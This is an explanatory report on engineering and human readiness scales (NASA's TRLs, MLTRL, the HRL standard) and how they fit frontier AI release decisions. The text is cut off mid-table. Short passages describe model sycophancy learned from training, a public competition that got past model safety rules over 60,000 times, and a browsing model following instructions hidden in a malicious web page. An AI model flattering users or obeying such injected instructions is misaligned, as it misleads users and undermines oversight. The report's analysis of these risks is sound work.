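# Deciding whether a frontier AI model is ready for release, beyond engineering maturity

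## What readiness levels measure and what a release decision settles

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale that engineers use to rate engineering maturity, meaning how far people have built a technology, integrated it and shown that it works in the conditions of its use. At level 1, someone has observed a basic principle, and at level 9, a system has done its job in real use. NASA devised the scale for spacecraft, and other government agencies and industries later adopted it.

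A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Before releasing one, a company needs to know whether it works, whether ordinary people can use it without coming to harm, and how much damage someone could deliberately do with it. Whether readiness scales can help with the release decision depends on how much of it they cover.

### Why NASA built the scale

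*Technology Readiness Level (TRL) as the foundation of Human Readiness Level (HRL)* reports that as space programmes grew more complex, NASA wanted a methodical way to judge the maturity of spacecraft technologies, because immature ones put performance, cost and schedule at risk. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the agency formally defined the levels in 1989 and adopted nine in the 1990s. In an early paper on the levels, Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen discussed how far a technology needs to develop before researchers can effectively pass it to the people who will build with it.

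NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, reports that bringing new technology into a project often leads to schedule slips and cost overruns, and occasionally to cancellation or failure. Reviewers often blame poorly defined requirements afterwards. NASA instead traces the problems to project teams, which often do not understand at the outset how mature their key technologies are and so cannot tell how much time and money to hold in reserve. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the office that audits US federal programmes, similarly reports that costs grew and schedules slipped in many programmes because managers had been too optimistic about how quickly a technology would mature.

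The nine levels in the table follow Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper that describes each one with an example.

| TRL | What the engineers have | Where they have shown it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A basic principle | Scientific research |
| 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative | On paper |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis and laboratory experiments |
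| 4 | Components that work together in a rough assembly (a "breadboard") | Laboratory |
| 5 | Components that work with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype | Relevant environment, on the ground or in space |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale | Space |
| 8 | The finished system | Qualification tests, on the ground or in space |
| 9 | The finished system | Actual missions |

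A technology advances through the levels by being tested successfully in the environments listed in the right-hand column. In a laboratory, engineers test whether it works at all and may ignore the conditions it will later meet. An operational environment is where the final product will be used. The "relevant environment" lies between them. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* defines it as the subset of operating conditions that stresses the doubtful part of the design, so it depends on what could make the technology fail. In Mankins's example, a new solar-cell material reaches level 5 when engineers build it into a real array and test it under simulated sunlight in a thermal vacuum chamber. A liquid-droplet radiator can reach level 6 only through a flight in space, because its success depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature acting together.

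A TRL records past performance. NASA's handbook appendix explains that an assessor assigns one by determining what engineers demonstrated and under what conditions. A rating can therefore lapse when a proven system moves into a different design or environment. NASA initially drops such a system to level 5, and further analysis may raise it to 6 or 7 if the new conditions turn out to be close to the old ones. Mankins treats upgrades similarly, with a new engine for an existing launch vehicle starting over at whatever level fits it. NASA's public explainer is stricter, and places a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells at level 1 while the original cells stay at 9. The sources differ on how far the rating falls, but in all three the new version does not keep the old one's 9.

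The scale's own users acknowledge its limits. GAO points out that a readiness assessment identifies specific gaps, such as missing performance data, but does not assign a level of risk to a project. NASA defines maturity for a specific application and operating environment, and its best practices guide defers to other NASA rules on the maturity of software itself. A frontier model is software with no single application, so anyone who gives it a TRL has to make some choices that NASA's definitions don't cover.

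### What human factors covers

Human factors studies people as part of the systems they use. It covers what people can perceive, remember and do, where they fail, and how designers can account for both. Suppose a tenant asks a chat model to summarise a long lease. To check the summary properly, the tenant has to read the lease, which is the work they wanted to avoid. Specialists call the effort and attention a task demands its workload. The tenant may also misread a correct summary, which is human error. After ten good summaries, they may stop checking and accept an eleventh that is wrong, which is overreliance. Trust is well calibrated when a person relies on the model where it is reliable and checks it where it is not. This is hard to achieve when the model writes equally fluently in both cases.

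Engineers have tended to deal with such matters late. Judi See, a systems engineer, led the work on the Human Readiness Level scale, a counterpart to the TRL scale that rates whether a technology is ready for its users. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, she explains that once the design is fixed, changing it is expensive and training users is the only remedy left. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), safety engineers similarly prefer a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices. Instructions and warnings come last because people may not follow them. This last group includes the notice under a chat window to check important facts.

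Part of the difficulty with language models comes from their training. Developers commonly tune a model on people's judgements of its answers, and people tend to approve of answers that please them. Ziosi and colleagues describe how a model can therefore learn to flatter its users at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. They add that even experts find it hard to check a model's work on very difficult tasks, such as finding an error in an advanced proof. A better interface or a longer manual would not remove either problem.

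NASA's handbook includes human factors engineers in readiness assessments, and one of the examples of level 6 in its best practices guide is a test of the Orion spacecraft's suit system with people wearing the suits in a vacuum chamber. But a technology passes level 6 when its measured performance agrees with the engineers' predictions. The assessment covers whether the wearer understood the suit, or trusted it too much, only if someone chose to predict and measure that.

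### What a release decision settles

When releasing a model, the developer decides who gets access and which functions they get. A model that can run code or browse the web can do more good and more harm than the same model confined to conversation. The developer also chooses safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse, and decides whether to publish the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can use published weights to run the model.

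Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its April 2026 policy on catastrophic risks, defines five forms of deployment, which fit into four broader kinds of access.

**Internal use** gives only the developer's own staff access to the model. Meta expects that losing control of an AI system may be about as likely with internal use as with any other form of release. It considers misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons more likely once outsiders have access. Ziosi and colleagues note that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public launches.

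Under **limited access**, some outsiders have the model. Meta distinguishes between giving a final model to a small set of vetted parties and trying a model on a small percentage of ordinary users before a wider launch. Vetting controls who the users are, while a percentage trial only limits how many people a fault can reach. Either can be a step in a staged release, in which a developer widens access or adds functions over time.

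Under **general access**, anyone, or any customer, can use the model through the developer's products, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Meta calls this a closed release. The developer can still watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, outsiders can download the model and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and safeguards that run on its servers no longer apply to them. Safeguards inside the model are also fragile. Ziosi and colleagues review techniques that train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and report that determined users can easily restore it, for instance by training the model further.

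The same model can thus be ready for one kind of access and unready for another. A TRL cannot express this well because it describes what a technology has done in a given environment, whereas the choice between general access and open weights depends largely on who will have the model and what they can change.

### What a TRL of 9 leaves open

A finished chat model with hundreds of millions of users arguably meets the definition of level 9 once its developer has connected it to the rest of the product and run it for months in the setting it was built for. But developers often replace the model behind a chat product, and if a new model is like Mankins's new engine, it starts below level 9. A month or so of smooth service might be enough to raise it to that level, since Mankins places the last round of bug fixing within level 9 and mentions thirty days after launch as a possible end point.

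Even if the model deserves its 9, the rating doesn't measure whether the model misleads its users. A sycophantic model can run without an outage while confirming its users' mistakes, and the harm may build up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers test many safeguards on short exchanges, whereas some of the most severe effects emerge over long use. They cite a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. He had talked with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, over months and many separate chats, in which the model gave him harmful advice.

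The rating also doesn't measure whether the model is dangerous in some people's hands. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition, reported in 2025, in which participants tried to make AI models break their own safety rules. They succeeded more than 60,000 times, against models already in service from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The count doesn't measure how much harm the attacks could have done, but it shows that people who try hard enough can get past the safeguards of a model in full operation.

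Level 9 requires *successful* operation, which arguably excludes a product that misleads its users. This requirement works well enough for a spacecraft, because everyone knows the mission's objectives before launch. A general-purpose chat model has no such list of objectives. The flattering model passes if its developer defines success as a stable service that people come back to. It may fail if success includes leaving users better informed, but somebody then has to measure what users come away believing, and the TRL definitions contain no method for that. The idea of a relevant environment suggests that a proper test has to include users if they are part of what can make the product fail, but this extends NASA's idea, and the nine levels don't already require it.

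A developer could instead rate engineering maturity, readiness for users and potential for misuse separately, and would then have to decide how to use the ratings. A **readiness profile** shows them side by side without combining them.

A **gate** is a minimum that a model must meet on one dimension before release, however good its other ratings are. NASA uses TRLs in roughly this way, typically asking for level 6 before a technology goes into a flight system. Meta's framework has gates for catastrophic risk, though the company says it may also consider other factors in its final decisions.

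**Compensation** means that strength on one dimension of a combined score can offset weakness on another. Established risk management sometimes allows this, accepting one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unsettled how far such methods apply to frontier AI, and in particular whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

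TRLs also complicate any combined score because they form an **ordinal scale**, which ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distance between them. Mankins's notes on cost suggest how uneven the steps are. The early levels cost little, level 8 is typically the most expensive for a new technology, and level 9 costs less than level 8.

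## Technology Readiness Levels and their adaptation to machine learning

Most of the evidence on whether technology readiness levels (TRLs) help people make decisions comes from American weapons programmes. The US Department of Defense has required TRLs in all its new procurement programmes since 2001, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the outcomes of such programmes. Researchers have since adapted the scale to machine learning, but there is much less evidence about the results.

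### Whether maturity predicts cost and delay

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) applied Technology Readiness Levels to 23 technologies and concluded that programmes are more likely to succeed if developers show that a technology is mature before building it into a product.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reviewed 52 weapons programmes and found that research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9% in programmes that began with immature technologies and by 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. GAO's figures a year later were 32.3% and 2.6%. According to *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), the later assessment covered 62 programmes and divided them by whether they had reached TRL 7 at the start of development. Those that had not ran 20 months late on average, while the rest were practically on time.

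These gaps are large, but GAO compared programmes as it found them. An ambitious programme is likely to need newer technology and also to be harder in other ways, so its ambition may explain some of the extra cost. The mature group was also small. In the later assessment, only 16% of systems had fully mature technologies when development began, which is about ten programmes if GAO counted all 62. The two years' figures probably overlap, since an annual audit of the largest programmes will cover many of the same ones each year.

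Olechowski and colleagues cite two academic studies with different results. Katz and colleagues, who studied 37 weapon systems, found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. Azizian and colleagues found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and having better systems or better-run programmes. These results are compatible if outcomes depend on the state of the technology, and an assessment changes little unless somebody acts on it.

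Long after TRLs became compulsory, the Department of Defense was still starting weapons programmes with immature technologies. Army Times, in *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), quotes GAO's count of programmes on a fast-track route meant to field weapons within five years. Of 40 programmes between 2018 and 2025, 18 entered with immature technologies, some of them below TRL 3. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO recommends that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

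All of these studies concern money and time, and none tested whether a higher TRL meant less harm to the people who used the system or lived near it. They give AI developers a reason to check maturity before committing to a launch date, but not to treat a high TRL as evidence that a release will be safe.

### What engineers find difficult about the scale

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP, Bombardier and Google, and read company and industry guidelines. They identified 15 difficulties with TRLs, but with so few organisations they could not say how common each one is. All the interviews concerned hardware, including those at Google, where they spoke to managers in consumer electronics and not to software developers.

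TRL ratings depend on who gives them. An engineering manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will "interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". Sometimes the only person who knows a technology well enough to rate it is the person leading its development. At Bombardier, reviewers who had all read the same definition disagreed about whether a simulation could replace a physical test. According to *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, a pilot study of an alternative scale, the literature suggests that nobody has thoroughly validated NASA's version. If an AI company rated its own models, the staff who know a new model best would have a similar conflict of interest, because they work for the company that wants to sell it.

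Organisations also let projects proceed with technologies below the required minimum level. BP's procedure for this requires 15 people to sign, including engineers, vice presidents and independent verifiers. Defense Department guidance leaves the decision to a named authority, who considers the project manager's plans for reducing the risk. Projects commonly reach a checkpoint with a technology that isn't ready, but Olechowski and colleagues found no formal procedure at the other organisations, and a minimum that managers can waive informally is closer to a recommendation.

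The difficulty most relevant to AI is that engineers assign TRLs to individual components, but failures can occur where components meet. A technology manager at BP with 18 years in the industry blamed many of the big problems they had seen on poor management of interfaces. An engineer at Alstom said a technology isn't ready unless it works with what surrounds it, but the company had not found a way to include this in its TRL procedure.

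### A version for machine learning

Unlike a conventional program, which does what its code specifies, a machine learning model gets its behaviour from its training data, and its performance can decline when the data it processes in use start to differ from them. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts NASA's scale to account for this. Its framework, Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), has ten levels, and a team has to pass a review to leave each one.

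| Level | What the team does | What the review involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. First principles | Works out an idea and its mathematics | The research lead judges whether it is sound |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Runs small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Fellow researchers check the experiments |
| 2. Proof of principle | Runs the model in a simulated setting and writes formal research requirements | Reviewers compare the results with earlier claims |
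| 3. System development | Rewrites experimental code so that others can test and maintain it | Engineers join the researchers |
| 4. Proof of concept | Tries the model on real data from possible applications | Reviewers consider usefulness, privacy and security |
| 5. Capability | Hands the technology from researchers to a mixed product group | Reviewers confirm that the research tests are complete |
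| 6. Application development | Writes product-quality code for particular uses | Reviewers check the code, ethics and legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Connects the model to existing systems and tests critical scenarios | Reviewers examine the tests and the flow of data |
| 8. Mission-ready | Tests the finished system under expected conditions | All interested groups go through every requirement |
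| 9. Deployment | Monitors the system and plans the next version | Owners repeat the review at regular intervals |

In MLTRL, the release decision comes at the end of level 8. By then the team should have run the system in "shadow mode", where it processes live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs, and in a "canary" test, where a small share of the traffic goes to the new version first. Level 9 begins with deployment, and most of its requirements concern monitoring, whereas NASA's level 9 requires success in real missions. A newly launched model could therefore be at level 9 in MLTRL without meeting NASA's standard for that level.

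Researchers dominate the review panel at the beginning, product managers join around level 4, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Reviewers either pass the technology or return a list of specific tasks. At each review, they also go through an ethics checklist that each organisation writes for itself.

Teams record all this on a **TRL Card**, a document that grows as the technology advances. The card names the owners and reviewers, identifies the versions of the code, model and data, and lists things developers tend to know but not write down, such as biases in the data and cases where the model fails. The preprint, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021), gives the fullest account of the cards. In that version, each requirement also has a risk score, the probability of failure multiplied by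 the component's value on a scale from 1 to 10.

Lavin and colleagues call a project's return to an earlier level a **switchback**. A *discovery switchback* happens when a team finds a technical gap while putting components together. A *review switchback* happens when a panel decides to send part of a system back, often because business priorities have changed. An *embedded switchback* is built into the process. For example, any change to a component of a system in service sends the changed version back to level 7 or earlier. A switchback need not stop the whole project. One team building software to spot meteors in video of the night sky returned a promising new training method from level 8 to level 7 so that the rest of the system could go ahead without it.

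Reviewers give the whole system the level of its lowest-rated component. Even a small weakness in one component can make the system fail, as another of the paper's examples shows. A photo app for sorting rubbish chains several models together and takes input from the user between steps. If the first model gets slightly worse, the user's input may hide the decline until an unusual photo makes the app fail altogether.

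Engineers in other industries have used the same rule for years, but Olechowski and colleagues found them dissatisfied with it. A manager at BP described a blowout preventer, which seals an oil well in an emergency. It had new valves that nobody had tested under the sea. The valves were at TRL 3, so the entire device was rated TRL 3, which alarmed senior management, although a test in a pressure chamber could have brought the valves to TRL 5 quickly and easily. The low rating was a good reason not to install the device but a poor guide to how much work remained. Even at NASA, whose written guidance favours lowering the whole vehicle's level when a less mature part goes in, interviewees said the question was still under consideration.

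The rule can also rate a system too highly. If every component is at level 8, the system is rated level 8 too, even if the components don't work together. MLTRL partly compensates by having the team test the assembled system at its integration level.

### One method, two products

The paper's most detailed example is a method for finding unusual images. It began at level 0 with a mathematical question about how a model might arrange images in a curved space. At level 1, the researchers found that one kind of geometry naturally sorts unlabelled data into a hierarchy. At level 2, they created artificial images with known features and checked whether the model detected them. The model identified unusual images well enough for the team to continue.

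Between levels 3 and 5 the team chose two applications, finding defects in metal surfaces and helping pathologists examine brain tissue for cancer. Reviewers then added requirements that users be able to understand why the model had flagged an image and how confident it was, and that a human expert stay involved. A check on the data also raised the concern that if pathologists mostly gave the model the slides they found hardest, the data it collected would drift away from ordinary cases.

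The applications were then developed separately. The manufacturing product went through levels 6 to 9 fairly smoothly. However, images differed enough between sites to upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the team added a check for this to its automatic tests. The medical product needed more research at level 6, with advice from clinicians, before a pharmaceutical company took it over to build into its own software.

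The preprint prints a sample card for the medical version. It gives an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer, and a readiness level of 4. The rest of the card explains how both can be true. The developers assume that images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a different source would mean retraining the full model. Nobody has validated it for other diseases. (The card lists S. Wozniak and S. Jobs as the product's owner and reviewer, so the numbers are probably best taken as an illustration.)

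All of the paper's examples are success stories told by people who designed the framework. Lavin and colleagues often say that a team would have missed some problem without MLTRL, but they don't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use it. Their evidence is weaker than GAO's, which at least compares one group of programmes with another. The examples do show that the process is workable in quite different projects. Lavin and colleagues compare it to a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot.

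### Readiness falls as the claim widens

The same image method was at different stages in a factory and in a pathology laboratory. The European Commission's AI Watch project had already studied this pattern across AI as a whole. Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, drew charts that plot a technology's readiness against its generality, meaning how wide a range of abilities or situations it claims to cover. High levels were achievable for narrow technologies and out of reach for more general ones. (The abstract has "low TRLs" out of reach for the general ones, evidently a slip.)

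Suppose a program translates weather bulletins from English into French. Its developers might bring it to TRL 9 after a few years of service. If they claim instead that it translates any text, the same program might drop to TRL 3 or 4, because they would also need evidence from contracts, poems and medical notes.

Some of this trade-off follows from how TRLs work, since a wider claim brings in more conditions to test and more ways to fail. Its steepness at any given time is an empirical matter, and the charts are out of date on this point. They date from 2020, with a revised edition by Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) in *AI Watch*, and general-purpose chat models have since come into everyday use for many tasks. The charts therefore don't prove that a general technology can't reach a high level today, though wide use doesn't show that a model has been proven in each of its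 uses.

A chat model that has drafted letters for office workers for a year with few complaints may deserve a 9 for drafting, but it would need separate evidence for medical triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review that rates medical AI studies on an adapted TRL scale, gives an idea of that evidence. On its scale, a system tested on existing patient data and validated within the same study gets a 4. For a 6, researchers must collect new data under a stated protocol and have clinicians interact with the system. An 8 means routine use in an institution. When a study reports too little to decide between two levels, it gets the lower one.

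The year of letters would not count on that scale. A model might be at level 4 for triage, based on good results on old case records, and at level 9 for drafting. Calling it "a TRL 9 model" is neither true nor false until its use is specified. In *RAIL*, a paper on rating AI projects automatically, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) likewise conclude from the AI Watch work that a readiness level is ill-defined unless its scope is fixed. They rate each project for the full scope its developers claim, so if the evidence covers only part of that scope, the project gets only the level that the evidence supports for the whole.

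A TRL records what somebody has demonstrated, so a general-purpose model's TRL for one task does not establish its TRL for another. Evidence from one task can still be a fair reason to expect good results in another, since a model that reads contracts carefully when drafting may well read symptoms carefully in triage. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* cautions that research breakthroughs, which often take the form of good benchmark results, do not directly become usable technology.

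Developers don't control what people do with a general chat model. A company can state that its product is for drafting, but a user with chest pain can still describe the pain and ask whether to go to hospital. Rating the model's readiness only for its stated uses would miss cases like this, and there are too many possible uses to rate them all. A workable compromise might be to rate the intended uses and a short list of common or dangerous unintended ones, and to restrict the model where those ratings are too low.

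### Prompts, tools and updates

None of Lavin and colleagues' worked examples is a general-purpose language model, so applying MLTRL to a frontier model takes some extrapolation. They mention language models in passing, saying that a short summary card like those on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, is too simple for systems with such serious consequences.

The rule on updates carries over best to frontier models. A developer that replaces the model behind a chat product would go back to level 7 and repeat the integration tests before launch. These would include comparing the old and new models on what Lavin and colleagues call a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases used to test every version. The value of the comparison would depend on the quality of those cases.

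It is less clear what should count as a change. Rewording a sentence in the system prompt, the instructions developers place before each conversation, can alter the model's behaviour without changing the model itself. Lavin and colleagues quote a maxim from an earlier paper on machine learning, "changing anything changes everything", which suggests treating the system prompt as a component. But if every small edit meant a full return to level 7, developers would either stop making useful corrections or stop following the rule. They would probably need a quick standard test for small edits, and a full review if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

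The lowest-component rule only partly works for tools. If a developer connects a well-proven chat model to a new payment tool at level 4, the combination is at level 4, which seems right. But if the developer connects the model to a mature web browser, both parts are at a high level, and the system can now do something neither could do alone, such as read a malicious web page and follow the instructions hidden in it. The rule doesn't account for this, so the developer has to treat the combination as a new system and test it from the integration level upwards.

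Prompts are the hardest part to fit into MLTRL. Its monitoring relies largely on comparing current inputs with the training data to detect drift, and comparing outputs with the right answers once these are known. Unlike a rubbish-sorting app, which receives pictures of rubbish, a chat model receives whatever people type, and many of their questions have no agreed right answer, even later. *Metamorphic testing*, one of the methods at level 7, may help because engineers can compare the answers to related inputs without knowing which answer is correct. For example, they might ask the same medical question in formal and informal English and check whether the advice stays the same, although consistent advice can still be wrong.

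Many businesses build products on a model that another company owns. Under the preprint's framework, a team with an off-the-shelf model can start at level 3, as long as it skips no later level. According to Lavin and colleagues, firms usually fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data and deploy it directly, skipping levels 5 to 7. A firm that buys access to a frontier model is also unlikely to see the training data or the developer's internal reviews, which it would need for a complete TRL Card. If the developer updates the model, a component of the firm's product changes, perhaps without the firm knowing. The firm could apply the update rule only if the developer announced changes in advance or kept the old version available while the firm tested the new one.

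MLTRL helps least with deliberate misuse. Its security checks cover attacks on the system, such as corrupting the training data or working out whether a particular person's record was in it. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack is using the model as built, and could get better help from a more mature product. An organisation could add misuse to its ethics checklist, but it would have to decide for itself what to test and which results should stop a release.

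## The Human Readiness Level standard

The Human Readiness Level (HRL) scale rates how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. Its nine levels match the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs) one for one. A project can therefore have two ratings, a TRL for whether the technology works and an HRL for whether people can use it safely and effectively. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published the scale as the US national standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021.

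A draft of the standard, HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), defines human readiness as a technology's readiness for use by the intended users in the intended operational environment. The definition excludes whether those users are physically and mentally fit for the job. Some authors instead use the term for users' preparedness, including their training and procedures, as *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) does for military AI. The developer of a public chat model has little control over its users, most of whom will never take a course in using it, so most of what the developer can improve falls under the HFES definition.

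### Why engineers wanted a second scale

*Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) illustrates the need for HRLs with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that the US Army fielded at TRL 9. Its designers had aimed for a specific probability of destroying the target and assumed that the soldier firing it would perform perfectly. Firing took 18 steps, and when soldiers operated the missile, the probability was 30% lower. See argues that an HRL scale would have revealed the problem before the Army fielded the weapon.

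Her source is a 1986 newspaper report that is ambiguous about the size of the shortfall. The Stinger was designed to succeed 60% of the time and may have managed 42%, or only 30%. It is also unclear whether a low HRL would have made the Army wait. But anyone could have counted the 18 steps on paper, and a trial with ordinary soldiers would probably have exposed the problem early.

HFES cites rough estimates that a project has committed about 70% of a system's lifetime costs by the detailed design phase, and that changes can cost 60 to 100 times more once the design is final. These estimates date from the 1990s and concern systems in general, so they may not apply to a chat model, whose developer can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. They fit faults from training better, because training is slow and expensive to repeat.

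Hector Acosta proposed HRLs at an aerospace medicine meeting in 2010, and Eric Phillips developed a nine-level version in a master's thesis the same year. Fifteen experts reviewed it, saw its value and asked for more detail. In 2015 Mica Endsley, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that programmes should have to use HRLs along with TRLs. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later interviewed 26 designers and developers, who liked the concept but wanted it built into the tools they already had. A working group of 38 specialists then refined the scale, and See chaired the committee that wrote the standard.

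All of this is evidence that experts find the scale sensible. See's history mentions no comparison of projects with and without HRLs, so the evidence for HRLs is weaker than GAO's evidence for technology maturity.

### Three phases and nine levels

The table condenses the levels as HFES describes them.

| Phase | HRL | What the team does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic research and development | 1 | Studies the human abilities and limits that bear on the idea |
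| | 2 | Writes design guidelines and looks for likely errors and misuse |
| | 3 | Turns users' needs into requirements for the system |
| Technology demonstrations | 4 | Tries rough mock-ups on parts of the task |
| | 5 | Tests working prototypes on realistic parts of the task, with users from outside the design team |
| | 6 | Tests a full prototype in a realistic setting, emergencies included, with representative users |
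| Full-scale testing, production and deployment | 7 | Tests the final development version in the setting where people will use it |
| | 8 | Tests the finished product in real missions, before full production |
| | 9 | Monitors how people perform with the product in service |

Test participants become more representative of real users as the technology becomes more realistic. Early on, a team may use students, colleagues or retired operators. Under a revision that HFES (2023) released for public comment, teams at level 5 and above can no longer rely on these convenient volunteers and must involve people who resemble the real users. Opinions and satisfaction ratings count as evidence at the lower levels, but from level 6 the emphasis is on objective measures, such as how many errors people make and how long they take.

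### How experts arrive at a rating

Human systems experts assign the ratings. They usually have an advanced degree or a certificate in human factors, safety, psychology or a related field. The draft standard gives them 99 questions across the nine levels. At level 2, for example, they consider whether the team has identified likely sources of human error. At level 4, they check whether test users performed well enough. If the team measured workload with a questionnaire, the answers must fall within an acceptable range before the system can advance.

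One question at level 6 is whether the team has a system for recording and resolving the problems that people have with the product after launch. The team can test it by deliberately causing human errors and checking whether the system traces them to the right cause. HFES points out that many supposed human errors result from designs that don't suit people.

The experts choose the questions that are relevant to each product, and the product completes a level when they can answer all of these positively and have documents to support the answers. *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, 2024) says the questions produce a single number that communicates a system's readiness for human use. The number is convenient for a busy manager, but it means little without the list of questions behind it, because two products at HRL 6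 may have been assessed on different ones.

The procedure has two other weak points. A product can move up from level 6 or 7 with a critical guideline unmet if the experts and the designers have agreed on a plan for resolving it. The draft also requires test users to be independent of the design team from level 5 onward, but it has no similar rule for the raters, whom the project hires and funds. As with TRLs, the people giving the rating may have an interest in the result.

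### What a lagging HRL signals

Ideally, the two ratings rise together. If the HRL lags, engineers are settling the design before anyone has shown that people can use it. HFES turns the size of the lag into a level of risk, both to the project and to the system's users. Up to TRL 5, a lag of one level is a moderate risk, two levels a high risk, and three or more a very high risk. From TRL 6, one level is already a high risk and two or more are very high, because the design is about to be frozen. (In the draft's chart the stricter rule only begins at TRL 7, but for a product near release the text and the chart agree.)

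It is often harmless for the HRL to be ahead of the technology readiness level (TRL). Early in a project, the HRL can safely be one or two levels higher, because a team can test sketches of a screen with users before any working software exists. The HRL cannot reach 7 until the TRL does, because from that level on the team has to test people using the real system.

Under this rule, the Army would have had a clear warning about the Stinger. If nobody had tried it with representative soldiers, it could not have been above HRL 4, five levels behind its TRL. The Army could not have used that gap to predict how many targets the missile would miss. The classification is not a measured probability of failure either, since the HRL-TRL chart rests on the reasoning above and the draft cites no data on how projects at each lag turned out.

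### A helmet display, level by level

See's 2021 article *Human Readiness Levels Explained* illustrates the scale with a helmet-mounted display, which projects text and symbols onto a transparent visor so a pilot can read them while looking outside. In HFES's detailed example of such a display, the aircraft is a mature technology but the display is new, so the display's human readiness starts at level 1.

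The team begins by studying how the display could affect a pilot. The image may lag behind the pilot's head movements or distort their perception of depth, and the extra weight may injure their neck in a sharp turn or an ejection. At level 2 the team writes guidelines for these risks and interviews pilots about their mistakes with older displays. At level 3 the guidelines become requirements, including a maximum load on the neck. The team also specifies that the helmet must fit 95% of male and female military personnel.

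At level 4, the team uses computer models of the body and of the pilot's workload to compare designs. It also decides which functions to automate and how a pilot can override them. At level 5, pilots fly parts of missions in a simulator while the team records their speed, errors, workload and awareness of the situation. The team also checks neck loads in crash tests with dummies. At level 6, the tests move to a full-motion cockpit simulator and cover a wider range of missions. The display goes into an aircraft at level 7, and the team repeats the tests with the production version at level 8. At level 9, once the display is in service, the team collects reports of near misses and records the workarounds pilots have invented.

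Engineers could bring the same display to a high TRL by showing that the image stays sharp and steady under vibration, but that would not show whether a pilot could eject safely while wearing it. At level 3, the HRL process sets the limit on neck load, because the helmet can still be made lighter by changing a drawing.

### Adoption by the Defense Department

According to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), the annual defence act for 2025 required the US Department of Defense to review the standard and report the HRLs of all its major programmes. HFES had campaigned for this for several years. The department announced that it had adopted the standard on 1 August 2025, in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). In the announcement, Chris DeLuca, an official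 responsible for the field, said the department previously had no way to quantify this kind of maturity. The Army was already applying HRLs in development and testing.

Companies that sell to the department may also have to use the scale. At a 2026 conference panel, reported by Censer in the magazine *Aerospace America*, See predicted that the scale would appear in their contracts. She also said that the Federal Aviation Administration was researching how HRLs fit its own processes. Another panellist, Sylvain Bruni of the engineering firm Aptima, said "you are going to fail" if human readiness lags technology readiness.

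The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, and adoption doesn't show that the scale works. The department's long-standing TRL requirement has not kept immature technologies out of its programmes. The department's announcement recommends that HRLs keep pace with TRLs but sets no minimum HRL for fielding a system, so a programme manager could report a low HRL and still proceed.

### Two exit criteria for machine learning

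*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the scale to systems that contain a machine learning model. In this version, a system can leave a level only after meeting both a technical criterion, such as the model's accuracy, and a social one, such as whether staff understand its output. Handley served on the committee that wrote the standard.

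One example is a tool that ranks maintenance jobs. Engineers, technicians and managers have many failure records, but they disagree about which jobs are urgent because they have different experience and read the records differently. A model that scores the jobs could make the ranking more consistent and save time.

| HRL | Technical criterion | Social criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Identify the records the model needs | Study the staff's tasks and how they interpret records |
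| 2 | Collect, label and clean the records | Choose guidelines for presenting results to staff |
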